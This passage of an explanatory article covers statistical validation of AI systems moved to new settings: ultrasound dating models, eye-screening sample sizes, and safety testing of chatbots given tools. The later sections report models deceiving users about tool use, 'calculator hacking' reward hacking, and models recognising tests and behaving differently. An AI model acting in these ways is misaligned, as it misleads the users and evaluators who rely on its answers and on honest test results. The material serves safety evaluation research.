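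The operators in both cities were novices, but the system rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi. The Chicago operators had received a handout, verbal instructions and a brief demonstration. The researchers then revised the training, and the Nairobi operators received six hours of hands-on practice. The better training probably explains much of the difference, although the women and operators also differed between the two cities.

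Other developers started with ordinary hospital scans. In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than two million images from Australia, India and the UK. Its average error was 1.7 days at 14–18 weeks, and it gave a measure of uncertainty for each estimate based on image quality. The protocol *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned test with a handheld device in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The system to be tested was apparently trained on the same collection.

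More such tests are needed. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* cites an analysis of 17 studies on using AI to date pregnancies, only one of which came from a low- or middle-income country.

### How many patients a study needs

Suppose an eye-screening system has a sensitivity of 93% on its old camera, and a clinic wants to rule out a fall of five percentage points on a new one. It accepts a 5% risk of approving a camera whose sensitivity has really fallen by five points. It also wants an 80% chance of approving a camera that is just as good as the old one. The approximate number of sick patients required is

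n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, 0.93, and d is the margin, 0.05. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The clinic needs about 160 sick patients. If 12% of the people screened have the disease, it must test about 1,340 people to find that many. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple both sample sizes.

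The two handheld studies of AEYE-DS had 317 and 362 participants, but only about 40 sick patients each. Their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a sensitivity 13 or 14 points lower than the one measured on the tabletop camera. The formula gives a margin of error of about ten points for 40 sick patients, and combining the two studies would reduce it to about seven.

According to FDA's summary, the software found every patient with disease at or above level 43 on a standard severity scale. The cases it missed were therefore at the milder end of what it is meant to detect, so a possible loss of sensitivity is less worrying.

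A clinic can screen fewer people by recruiting extra patients already known to be sick. But these patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and the study can no longer measure positive predictive value directly.

The figure of 160 also assumes that the old sensitivity is exactly 93%, but that number comes from a study with its own uncertainty. If the clinic tested the old and new cameras on separate groups, it would need about 320 sick patients in each group, or roughly 5,400 people in total.

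Testing both cameras on the same patients can require far fewer patients, because only sick patients whose two results disagree affect the difference in sensitivity. When the two sensitivities are equal, we can replace p(1 − p) in the formula with the share of sick patients whose results disagree.

If the results disagree for 4% of sick patients, the clinic needs about 100 sick patients, or about 820 people in total. If they disagree for 10%, it needs about 250 sick patients, which is more than the original 160 but far fewer than the 640 needed for two separate groups.

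Another reason testing pregnancy dating requires fewer people is that every woman contributes an error in days, whereas only the minority who are sick contribute to an estimate of sensitivity.

### Testing a language model in a new interface

A developer that gives a chatbot tools can follow much the same procedure, sending identically worded requests to the model with and without tools. If the version with tools also has different instructions or filters, the developer can test those changes separately to see which one matters. Because a model's answers to the same request may vary, the developer should send each request to each version several times.

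The developer also needs to check that the model understands the requests and can use the new interface, for example by giving it a harmless task that requires the same steps. The developer should record a crash or a timeout as a non-answer, not as a refusal.

Scoring has to cover actions as well as words, so the developer should record every tool call and check what changed in the test environment, such as whether money left an account.

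In a hypothetical test, a developer sends the model 300 harmful requests through both interfaces and counts a run as unsafe if the model helps with the request in words or actions.

| | Safe with tools | Unsafe with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in chat | 270 | 24 |
| Unsafe in chat | 3 | 3 |

The unsafe share rises from 2% in chat to 9% with tools. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 4 to 10 percentage points, so the model fails a test that allows an increase of at most two points. In the table, 24 requests led to unsafe results only with tools, and reading those runs may show why. If the developer then changes the model's instructions to prevent these failures, it needs new requests to test the change.

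### What a perfect score allows

Suppose instead that the model with tools does nothing unsafe in 300 trials. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, p is about 1%.

A service that handles a million similar requests a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, because testing 300 rewordings of one request reveals little about other requests.

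*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to get more information from a small test by estimating how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer. Two requests may both receive safe answers the first time, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in ten million. The researchers estimate these probabilities either by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful one.

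They then use the riskiest requests in the test to predict how risky the worst ones will be in a much larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

One study used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger before release, but a factor of ten is a large error for a developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. A developer can't use chat requests to forecast the behaviour of a browser agent if people will ask the agent for different things.

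### Where the medical method stops working

An eye-screening program can describe its patients and draw a sample of them, but nobody has a similar list of everything people might ask an agent to do. The agent's own actions also affect its later inputs. If it opens a different web page in one run, the rest of that run may have little in common with the others. A developer can compare the final outcomes but often can't match the runs step by step.

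Random samples are also a poor way to measure the risk from attackers, who can keep trying until something works and then use it repeatedly. The rule of three is little help in estimating this risk, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Developers need to let skilled testers adapt their attacks, and then report how often the testers succeed within one, ten or a hundred attempts.

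A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. A bridging study could then find the same result in both interfaces only because the model recognised both tests. Realistic requests reduce this problem, but an agent may still recognise a test from details such as an empty inbox or a bank with only three customers.

Some actions, such as transferring money, have no counterpart in the old interface, so non-inferiority to the old rate is not a sensible standard. The developer can instead set an absolute limit or compare the agent with the employee or software it would replace. Stringer and colleagues similarly compared their AI with sonographers.

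### Predictions from replayed conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

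The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers settled on their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time. Those tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

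Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which was a fairly accurate assumption because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption in 8.

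The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. Because the model and the type of conversation were the same, the remaining difference came mainly from the replay environment, including its imitation of the tools. This difference caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The interface therefore contributed more to these errors than the change in what users asked.

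The main tests excluded conversations with attached files and all traffic from the coding agent Codex. In separate work, the researchers found that simulating tools could make replays of agents more realistic. Outside evaluators can use public chat collections, although the resulting forecasts are less accurate.

Replay is easiest when a developer puts a new model into an existing interface. A new interface has no conversations to replay, but the developer could collect some by first releasing the agent to a small group of users, with a person required to approve any action that can't be reversed.
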